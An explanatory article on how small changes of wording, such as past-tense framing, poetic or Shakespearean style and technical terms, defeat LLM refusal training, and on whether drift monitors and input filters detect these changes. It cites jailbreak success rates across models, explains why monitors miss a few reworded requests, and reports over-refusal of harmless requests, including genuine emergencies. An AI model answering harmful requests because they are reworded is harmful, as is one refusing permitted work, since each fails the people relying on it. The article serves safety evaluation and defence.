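# Small changes of wording that break refusal, and whether input-distance measures can detect them

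## What does refusal training promise, and what does a drift monitor check?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means giving it a shorter round of training on selected examples to shape how it behaves towards users. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers check the result before release, mostly on a fixed list of requests. After release, users phrase their requests however they like, so some operators run a drift monitor, a program that compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm when a chosen statistic passes a threshold. A small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer, and if the monitor's statistic measures how far the inputs have moved from the sample, it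 may barely change.

### What refusal has to generalise over

Classic refusal training teaches a model to comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse outright if it is not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier models learned this rule.

A developer cares about what the user is asking for, but the model receives only the request's surface form, meaning its wording, tense, style, language and layout. "How do people bake bread?" and "How did people bake bread?" differ by one word, and most cooks would answer both with much the same recipe. If the questions were about making something dangerous instead, a model that refuses the first should also refuse the second.

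No training set can include every version of a harmful request. Three tenses, twenty languages and ten layouts give 600 versions of a single request, even without synonyms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) therefore argue in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusal depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour to all the other ways of asking. They cite studies in which safety training on English examples carried over to other languages, probably because models that learned mostly from English map other languages onto similar internal representations. Refusal can therefore extend beyond memorised sentences, but the training set doesn't show how far.

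Yuan and colleagues sent o3, an OpenAI model with conventional refusal training, two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the prompt that read like a terse engineering exercise, but refused the one that said more plainly what the user wanted to do. They attribute this to training that taught the model when to refuse but not what makes an output unsafe.

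Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to grade the reply instead of the prompt. During training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe reply gets zero reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. In a comparison of two otherwise matched models on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the model trained this way gave safer replies than the refusal-trained one to dual-use requests, which look legitimate but are harmful if answered in enough detail. The two did about equally well on openly malicious requests. The model still has to work out from the prompt what a reply would enable, so wording can still affect how it responds.

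In its September 2026 post on the path to GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, OpenAI still lists trained refusals as one layer of protection, alongside safety classifiers (separate programs that sort text into safe and unsafe) and offline detection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

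### Scoring refusal

A refusal test starts from a set of harmful requests, each in a single standard wording called the canonical prompt. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 requests in ten categories of harm from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The tester sends each prompt, altered or not, to the model and passes the reply to a judge, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model. The judge answers yes if the reply is unsafe compliance, meaning that it gives usable harmful content instead of refusing, and no otherwise. The judge compares the reply with the original request even when the model received an altered one, so a rewording that merely changes the subject doesn't count as a success. One of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judges had instructions to mark as safe any reply that opens with "Sure" but then gives nothing harmful.

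The choice of judge can affect the measured failure rate more than any other factor. For GPT-4o mini on unaltered harmful requests, the failure rate was 1% with each of two language-model judges and 34% with a rule-based judge.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Suppose every request has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe reply on each try. The attack success rate would be about 5% with one try per request, but about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) with twenty independent tries if a single unsafe reply counts as success.

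In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the test draws from and what the attacker may do. Two rates are worth comparing when their underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability properly. They liken careless comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They also point out that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

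A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also count over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of refusals and ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the model refused 6% of a set of harmless but delicate requests, and when they made up 30%, it refused 61%. Some current models still show this trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. However, OpenAI claims in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects.

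### Why anyone watches the inputs

Scores on the standard lists are now very high. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single requests that break the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Such a figure applies to the assessed conditions, the range of inputs and uses covered by the developer's safety assessment. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

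*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the conditions that change after a system's release: the prompts, the users, the retrieved documents and the model itself. Somebody therefore has to check whether the system is still operating under the conditions that the assessment covered.

The most direct check would be to count unsafe replies, but replies in deployment carry no labels recording whether the model should have refused. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that a safety classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal, and that a periodic review may take days or weeks to find the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that labels can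 also arrive late, never arrive, or vanish because someone has already corrected the fault.

Operators can pay people to label a sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels using a second language model. In one test, a question-answering model's error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, but the alarm came at around step 500. Monitoring inputs is appealing mostly because they are free and available immediately.

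### How a drift monitor works

To compare texts, a monitor represents each one as an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The embedding comes either from a separate program called a sentence encoder or from the language model's own hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar vectors, so the two bread questions should be close together and a question about mortgage rates far from both. An input-distance measure is a number for how far apart two texts, or two bodies of text, are, computed without using the model's replies. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for models that choose among options, takes an average over the model's final hidden layer and measures how far each new input is from its nearest neighbours in a pool of earlier ones.

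A monitor over a stream of inputs then works in five steps, for which Leong's design supplies the details:

1. Collect a reference sample while conditions are normal, and freeze it.
2. Keep a window of the most recent inputs, 100 or 200 in Leong's main experiment, dropping the oldest as each new one comes in.
3. Compute a statistic that compares the window with the reference. Leong's main detector reduces each input to a safety classifier's score and takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. A second detector compares embeddings directly.
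4. Set a threshold in advance. Leong ran 50 streams that contained no shift, noted the highest value the statistic reached in each, and put the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.
5. Raise an alarm when the statistic passes the threshold.

The alarm threshold trades off false alarms against delay. *SHIFT-JEV* sets its alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm. Such settings are fragile. On mixed production traffic, the false alarms of Leong's detector rose 5.4-fold until he recalibrated it on representative traffic. In 86.8% of runs on constructed shifts, the detector raised an alarm after the change and none on a matched unchanged stream. However, those shifts were crude, and most set harmful prompts against a harmless reference. Leong states that the test measures whether the detector catches changed scores, not lost accuracy.

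Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend this kind of check for deployed applications. They argue that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is episodic and limited to the attacks its designers foresaw, so monitoring has to continue during operation. They name the evidence an operator should log for each of fourteen threat categories. Under "model drift" they propose measuring how far the embeddings of current inputs have diverged from a trusted "golden" baseline, taken from training data or a curated validation set. Under "adversarial inputs" they propose a distance score for individual prompts, arguing that adversarial inputs often fall outside the region that everyday queries occupy. Their example is a forbidden request recast as fiction, so they expect distance to catch at least some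 changes of surface form.

That expectation can be tested, but their position paper argues for the measures without testing them. In the wider field, the review by Naveed and colleagues covers 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report one in live production. The reviewers also warn that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences.

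### Movement and danger

How far the inputs move and whether the model's behaviour gets worse are separate matters, which leaves four combinations.

| | Behaviour stays safe | Behaviour becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs move little** | Quiet monitor, no problem | Quiet monitor, failing refusals |
| **Inputs move a lot** | Alarm, no danger | Alarm, real danger |

If a cooking assistant's users ask about bread all year and switch to roast goose in December, the embeddings move a lot but the model is as safe as before. This is benign drift, a change in the inputs that doesn't change the rate of unsafe behaviour. An alarm about benign drift takes up some of the operator's time, and engineers who get too many learn to ignore them. A safety-relevant shift is a change in the inputs, of any size, that raises the rate of unsafe behaviour. A drift monitor is useful when such a shift is also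 large, as when many openly harmful prompts enter harmless traffic.

The problem cases are in the upper right of the table. Changing "do" to "did" in the bread question is about as small as an edit can be. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, the same change to harmful requests raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with twenty rewordings per request. Safety classifiers that read embeddings have a related weakness. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a drift of only 1% to 2% in the embeddings made them fail. That experiment simulated updates to the underlying model, not rewording by users, but there too a small change caused a large loss of performance.

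Whether a reworded request stands out also depends on the reference sample. If the sample contains only harmless questions, a harmful one may look unusual in any tense. But ordinary traffic includes some harmful requests that the model refused. If the sample comes from that traffic, the past-tense version is close to requests that the monitor already treats as normal.

The monitor is also unlikely to detect a small number of harmful requests. Suppose two of the last 200 inputs are reworded harmful requests and the model answers both. They can shift Leong's main statistic by at most 2/200, or 0.01, however strange they look. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.09 between two samples of 200 from identical traffic.

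## Does refusal survive a change of tense?

In most of the 2024 models tested, refusal did not survive a change to the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put 100 harmful requests into the past tense and tried each up to twenty times. Eight of the ten models they tested gave an unsafe reply to at least 74% of the requests, though seven of those eight had refused at least 94% of the same requests in their original wording. Later tests found the same weakness in models released up to late 2025, but the design of those tests makes it harder to judge how large the weakness is.

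### How the experiment worked

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an ageing OpenAI model, reworded the requests. Its instructions contained three examples. Following these, it would turn "Write a guide to baking rye bread" into something like "How did people bake rye bread in the 2010s?" Besides changing the tense, this rewording turns an instruction into a question, adds a date, and drops the request for a guide. Some of its effect may therefore come from the question form.

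Each attempt used a new rewording. The rewording model and the target model both ran at temperature 1, so their outputs could vary from run to run.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion judged the replies with GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based heuristic. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that it fully answered the harmful request. Llama-3 70B could label a reply unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. They left out well-known tricks, such as telling the model how to begin its answer, because they wanted to expose a gap in generalisation rather than build the strongest possible attack.

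The table gives attack success rates as percentages of the 100 requests, with up to twenty attempts for each reworded request.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (rule-based judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
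| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 56 |

Llama-3 8B did best, but with the help of a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that urged it to avoid harmful content. The other models ran with their default prompts.

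R2D2, at the bottom of the ranking, is a research model that its makers trained to withstand greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack in which a program searches for a string of characters that breaks the refusal when added to the request. That training did little against plain English requests in the past tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the past tense with GCG on OpenAI's models. They took GCG strings that other researchers had found using Vicuna, an open model, and tried them on the same requests. By the Llama-3 judge's count, the strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same rate as the past tense. On the newer GPT-4o, the strings worked on only 1% of requests. GCG was already a known attack by then. The past tense, which nobody had yet published as an attack, worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, a higher rate than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

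The judges differ considerably on how bad the failures were. The Llama-3 judge gave the lowest past-tense rate for every model, between 17 and 42 percentage points below the GPT-4 judge. Part of the gap is probably because it requires specific details. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, independently each time, then over twenty attempts it would report a success on about a third of the requests that the model had handled safely every time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The 88% for GPT-4o is therefore best read alongside the Llama-3 judge's 65%, which is still a very large rise from 1%.

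### One attempt or twenty

The headline rates describe a persistent user. With a single past-tense attempt per request, the success rate on GPT-4o was 57%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not state how many times they tried each direct request. If they tried each once, the like-for-like comparison is 1% against 57%, and if they tried each twenty times, it is 1% against 88%. Either way, a single change of wording defeated the refusal on more than half of the requests.

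The two past-tense figures also imply that success rates differ greatly between requests. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of a given request failing all twenty times would be 0.43²⁰, or about one in 21 million. All 100 requests should then have succeeded at least once, but twelve never did. The figures would fit if those twelve had no chance of success and the other 88 succeeded about 65% of the time, which averages out at 57%. The true pattern is probably less tidy, because on many models the success rate kept rising for about ten attempts before it levelled off.

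The twelve requests that failed in all twenty attempts might still succeed with more. A request with a 14% chance of success per attempt would fail twenty times in a row about one time in twenty. In a separate run on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark, Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 100 attempts per request and succeeded on all 50 with GPT-4o. Those were different requests, so the run doesn't show that the twelve would also have succeeded with more attempts, but it is a reason not to call them safe.

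Some later work reports both kinds of figure. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the attack success rate averaged over every pairing of a request with an attempt, and also "pass@N", the fraction of requests that at least one of N attempts breaks. On a collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the paper's training method hardly changed the average success rate, but many requests that at least one template had previously broken were no longer broken by any. A low average can also hide many requests that someone could get answered by trying enough times.

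For the past tense on GPT-4o, the single-attempt and twenty-attempt rates are both high. The single-attempt rate is closer to what a user would see if they happened to phrase a harmful request as a question about the past, while the twenty-attempt rate applies to someone who notices the refusal and keeps rephrasing.

### Is it really the past tense?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment in the future tense, where "How did people bake rye bread?" would become "How will people bake rye bread?" The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model, as judged by GPT-4. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a success rate of 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense. The researchers suspect that models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about what might happen.

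But rewording requests in the future tense also raised the failure rate, from 1% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 59% for Gemma-2 9B. Much of the effect on those two models therefore cannot be due to the past tense itself. It may come from turning an instruction into a question, moving the subject away from the present, or merely having twenty attempts. The study did not test twenty rewordings as present-tense questions, which would have helped to separate these explanations. R2D2 failed more often in the future tense than in the past under two of the three judges. By the Llama-3 judge's count, it failed on 65% of requests in the future tense and 56% in the past.

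The paper's appendix mistakenly repeats the past-tense rewording instruction where the instruction for the future-tense control should be, so readers of the paper alone can't tell how closely the two sets of rewordings matched apart from tense.

For most models, past-tense requests succeeded almost every time when they were about malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud, or government decisions. They succeeded consistently less often when they were about harassment, disinformation, or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think these requests contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. Each category's rate is based on only about ten requests, so small differences between categories mean little.

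They also noticed that the rewording tended to work when the original request asked for general knowledge and to fail when it was very specific, for example a request for a poem praising a particular event. One would expect this, because asking how people used to do something is a natural way to ask for a method but a poor way to ask for a poem.

### Reasoning models and their input filters

Changing the tense of a request succeeded about as often against OpenAI's o1 models as against the ordinary models, with rates of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview. The o1 models, which were new when the study was under way, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies, so one might expect these models to recognize a harmful request despite the change of tense.

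In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful. The model still answered because the question was about history, so the past tense had not hidden the danger in these cases.

The answers were less useful to an attacker than one would expect from the rates. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many "dual-use" replies, such as general advice on writing a certain kind of article when the original request had asked for the article itself. In their judgment, some replies that GPT-4 and Llama-3 had marked as unsafe did not meet OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak.

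OpenAI had also put input filters in front of the o1 models to block potentially harmful requests before the model could reply. On average, these filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters and did not try to evade them. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect reworded requests by monitoring inputs. The filters were built to recognise harmful requests, a more demanding task than measuring how far inputs have moved, and they still missed most of them after an automatic rewording.

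### The repair and its price

If refusal training fails on the past tense because it contained too few past-tense examples, adding some should help. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly split the 100 requests in half. They produced 394 past-tense rewordings of the first 50, paired each with the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pairs. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests.

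To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection. They kept the number of refusals at 394 and varied the number of conversations, so a mixture with 2% refusals contained roughly 19,300 conversations and one with 30% contained only about 900. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
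|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair carried over to new subjects, since none of the test requests had appeared in the fine-tuning data. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, no past-tense rewording succeeded in twenty attempts on each of the 50 requests. The rise to 2% in the next row comes from a single request.

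At 5%, however, the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests, about seven times as many as before. At 2% it kept most of its usefulness, but almost a quarter of the harmful requests still got through. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the 2% result is still better than that of Llama-3 8B, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. They expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

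Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not separately measure how the repair affected answers to harmless questions about the past. Damage seems most likely there, because a model that has just learned to refuse 394 questions about how people used to do things might also refuse to tell a student how medieval masons lifted stone. They also did not test whether the repaired model was better at refusing harmful requests reworded in other ways, such as in the future tense. The experiment shows that a developer can close a known gap, but not whether doing so closes similar ones. The researchers suggest that rejecting harmful outputs may be easier than patching every input that could lead to them.

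### What happened to later models

All the models in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 study are now old, and developers have had its results for two years. Tests from the second half of 2025 suggest that newer models have the same weakness.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported Anthropic's half, which concentrated on areas such as sycophancy, self-preservation and support for misuse. OpenAI (2025) published its half under nearly the same title. Its jailbreak tests used 60 prohibited questions from the StrongREJECT v2 benchmark, each in about twenty variations. The past tense was one of these variations, along with translations, encodings and distracting instructions.

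OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust to jailbreaks, but most vulnerable to the past tense. Older role-play jailbreaks and changes of style or format alone mostly failed on both. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted the past tense better, and failed mainly on encoded text, some translations into less common languages, and combinations of several attacks. The past tense worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering.

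OpenAI's report describes the past-tense results only in words, with no separate rate. Its main score averages over the most harmful tenth of all jailbreak attempts, regardless of type. The scoring was also unreliable. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. They still considered GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker.

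Two of the failures that OpenAI printed show why a single rate can mislead. In one, both Claude models were asked how people in the past had promoted a form of prejudice. They listed discriminatory laws and propaganda methods, most of which are in school textbooks, and added that knowing this history helps to counter it. In the other, o4-mini was asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, and it gave a detailed plan that an owner could still follow. OpenAI presents both as failures, but only the second is clearly unsafe compliance.

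The most detailed numbers on newer models come from *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025), a preprint that tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests about problems familiar in West Africa, including local forms of fraud, exam cheating and election interference. They put each request into English and Hausa, a major language of the region, and into four time framings (present, past, future, and a more convoluted mix of past and future). Each model answered the resulting 480 prompts once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. The results for the three simple framings, converted into attack success rates, were as follows.

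| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.2% | 84.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.8% | 81.7% | 33.3% |
| All three | 60.0% | 84.4% | 42.8% |

On a single attempt, the past framing made every model less safe, by 17.5 to 30 percentage points. Said and Sani read through the unsafe replies of all kinds and found that the most common type presented harmful instructions as a history lesson, much as o1 and the Claude 4 models had done.

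The 84% here can't be compared directly with the 57% for one attempt on GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that models have become worse. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o refused 99% of the direct requests, whereas these newer models gave unsafe replies to 60% of theirs. The most likely reason is that the requests are different. Many of the newer ones concern exam cheating, tampering with utility meters and the like, which developers may treat less strictly than weapons or malware. Said and Sani also wrote their own scoring rules. Because so many direct requests already got unsafe replies, the past tense had far less room to raise the rate.

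Said and Sani also worded their past framing differently. Their example keeps the verb in the present tense and puts a phrase meaning "five years ago" in front. A harmless equivalent would be "5 years ago how do bakers make rye bread?" If that example is typical, they tested a reference to the past more than a grammatical tense. The framing still worked, which suggests that the historical setting matters more than the form of the verb.

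The future tense raised the success rate on all ten models in the 2024 study but lowered it on all three in this one. The different starting points may explain this, since the success rate can hardly fall on a model that already refuses nearly every direct request. The replies to future-tense requests may also have been less usable. Said and Sani's example sets the question ten years ahead, and a judge has less to object to in a speculative answer about methods that don't exist yet. They interpret the lower rate as extra caution by the models, but they did not test this against the alternative.

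Switching from English to Hausa made less difference than changing the tense. GPT-5.1 replied safely to 61.7% of present-tense requests in English and 30.0% in Hausa. In the past framing, the gap almost disappeared, with 16.7% safe replies in English and 15.0% in Hausa. The other two models were somewhat safer in Hausa than in English in all three simple framings.

The automatic judge seems to have been accurate enough for conclusions of this size. Two human experts checked 270 of the replies, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 234. Of the 36 mismatches, 26 were unsafe replies that the judge had rated safe, so the true failure rates are probably a little higher. The judge was also lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro, a related model. In a separate check on 150 replies, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe.

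GPT-5.1 is the most interesting of the three because OpenAI had already begun grading replies instead of prompts when it trained GPT-5. If GPT-5.1 kept that method, it was not enough to stop a historical framing from breaking refusal on these requests. GPT-6 Astra and the other 2026 models came after both tests. Their developers may have added past-tense refusals to the training data, a fix that took only 394 examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the rates from late 2025 may not apply to them.

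## Does refusal survive a change of style or format?

Whether refusal survives depends heavily on the change. Typos, or asking for the answer as a list, usually change the attack success rate by a few percentage points, and sometimes lower it. Asking for an answer in Shakespearean English can raise it by nearly thirty points, and rewriting the whole request as a poem raises it by more than fifty on some models. Most of the figures for everyday changes come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, so they are better evidence of which changes matter than of how today's models would score.

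### Taking the style out of a request

Requests often specify a form for the answer as well as a topic. For example, "Create a list of healthy snacks" combines the topic "healthy snacks" with the style pattern "create a list of". Many harmful requests in public benchmarks have the same structure. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) asked whether the style pattern makes these requests more likely to succeed, even though it adds nothing to their harmful purpose.

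They tested this by removing the pattern from the requests in seven benchmarks. GPT-4o cut each request down to its core, using only words already in it, and a second model checked that the core followed from the original. They discarded the 4% of requests that GPT-4o had left unchanged, which left 2,134 requests, each in two versions. They sent both versions to 36 models from seven families, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

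The full requests succeeded more often than the bare ones on 32 of the 36 models. Mistral's models had the largest gap, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, the only closed model in the test. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models had small gaps, and the style pattern made refusal more likely on some of them. Neither model size nor release date predicted the gap.

The two versions differ in more than style, however. "Healthy snacks" on its own isn't an instruction, so a model might respond with a definition or a question, which a judge would count as safe. In one of the paper's examples, the shortening also removed a demand for detailed instructions and a condition about equipment. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the short version leaves out part of the request.

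A smaller experiment addresses most of this problem. Xiao and colleagues prepared 50 core requests by hand, added each of six style patterns to them, and compared how the same 36 models responded to the requests with and without the patterns.

| Style | Harmless example | Average change in attack success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| List | "Create a list to explain how bread rises" | +1.5 |
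| Code | "Write a code function to explain how bread rises" | +3.5 |
| Legal | "Create a legal document to explain how bread rises" | +5.1 |
| Poem | "Write a poem to explain how bread rises" | +10.2 |
| News | "Write a news story to explain how bread rises" | +13.4 |
| Shakespeare | "Respond in Shakespearean English to explain how bread rises" | +28.7 |

All six patterns turn the core into an explicit instruction, but the list pattern raised the success rate by only 1.5 points. Adding an instruction therefore seems to have little effect by itself, and the larger increases probably come from the style. The effects also varied between models, which the averages don't show. The Shakespearean pattern raised the rate on 31 of the 36 models, while the legal pattern raised it on only 16.

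Lists are by far the most common of these styles in everyday use, and they weakened refusal the least. News stories are more concerning, because many people ask for them and the rise was more than 13 points.

### Fine-tuning in one style weakens refusal in that style

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate certain styles with harmless requests. During fine-tuning, a model is trained on thousands of harmless instructions that begin with phrases such as "create a list of", each paired with a helpful answer. They checked this against OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. The style patterns that had made harmful requests succeed shared more word pairs with that data than the patterns that had not.

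They then tested the idea directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, all asking for lists or all asking for poems. Any harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal somewhat, as earlier studies had found. The attack success rate rose most sharply when the harmful requests came in the same style as the fine-tuning data. It made little difference whether the style pattern came before or after the topic. Data in a variety of styles weakened refusal the least, and mixing in instructions without any style pattern prevented most of the rise.

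After fine-tuning on "Create a list to", the model became more likely to answer harmful requests for a list, even when they were worded differently. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only the opening words.

This is a practical problem for companies that adapt a model to their own work. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on thousands of legal documents wants it to write in their style and has no reason to expect weaker refusals. Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeStyle, which rewords harmful requests into the style of the fine-tuning data, pairs them with refusals, and adds them to that data. In their main experiments, they added 50 such examples to 10,000 ordinary ones.

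The table shows how fine-tuning changed the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning data. The middle column is for safety examples in their original, varied wording.

| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Safety examples, original wording | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
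| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespeare | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The researchers repeated the comparison with a Qwen model, a Gemma model and two general-purpose fine-tuning datasets. Their rankings imply that SafeStyle gave the lowest attack success rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and data. The exception was Gemma on code-style data, where a safety instruction in the system prompt did slightly better. The models also learned the desired style about as well with SafeStyle as with the other defences.

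For lists, though, safety examples in their original wording worked almost as well. Matching the style mattered most for Shakespearean English, followed by legal documents and poems, and mainly when the harmful requests used the style the model was fine-tuned on. After legal-style fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged over all six styles fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and by 0.9 with the original wording, a negligible difference. Without safety examples, the same fine-tuning raised the success rate by 52 points even on the benchmarks' original requests. In that case, refusal had failed almost everywhere, not only on legal-style requests.

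### Typing errors, slang and jargon

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), one of the seven benchmarks in the style study, has the best figures on how ordinary users' writing habits affect refusal. It contains 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, all worded as plain commands. Xie and colleagues reworded each instruction in twenty ways and measured how often eight models, including GPT-4o, complied, with one reply per request.

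The table covers the rewordings a user might produce without trying to get past a refusal. Changes are in percentage points, and the averages are simple means over the eight models.

| Change | Average change in compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −3.9 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1.3 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3.4 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5.0 | −4 to +14 |
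| Technical terms | +13.5 | +8 to +19 |

With 440 requests and one reply to each, a change of two or three points could easily be chance. Misspellings changed the rate by at most three points on five of the eight models. The clearest exceptions were Gemma 7B, where the rate rose 12 points, and Llama-3 8B, where it rose 8.

Using technical terms was the only change in the table that increased compliance on every model. This fits the case of OpenAI's o3, which answered a dangerous question when the question was worded like an engineering exercise. The result is unwelcome because specialists use technical terms all the time, so their presence is no reason for a monitor to flag a prompt.

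Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense rewording also turned commands into questions, so the question form might have contributed to its success. In Xie and colleagues' test, the question form alone raised GPT-4o's compliance by 2 points and lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 1. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the effect of the question form looks far too small to explain the 57% success rate of a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o.

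Xie and colleagues found that some other changes affected compliance more than the user's writing style did. Translation greatly increased compliance in some cases and greatly reduced it in others. Omitting the markers that normally surround a user's message raised compliance by 7 to 30 points on Llama-2 and Gemma models.

Format can also cause over-refusal. *SentryBench* (2026) tests AI agents that handle reports for public-safety services. With the same defences, Anthropic's small Haiku model wrongly refused 18% of genuine emergencies when they came as call transcripts and 83% when they came as terse disaster reports. The paper attributes the difference to the form of the report rather than the level of danger. However, the transcripts were also more explicit, so the terse reports may have given the model less information.

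### Changes made to defeat a model

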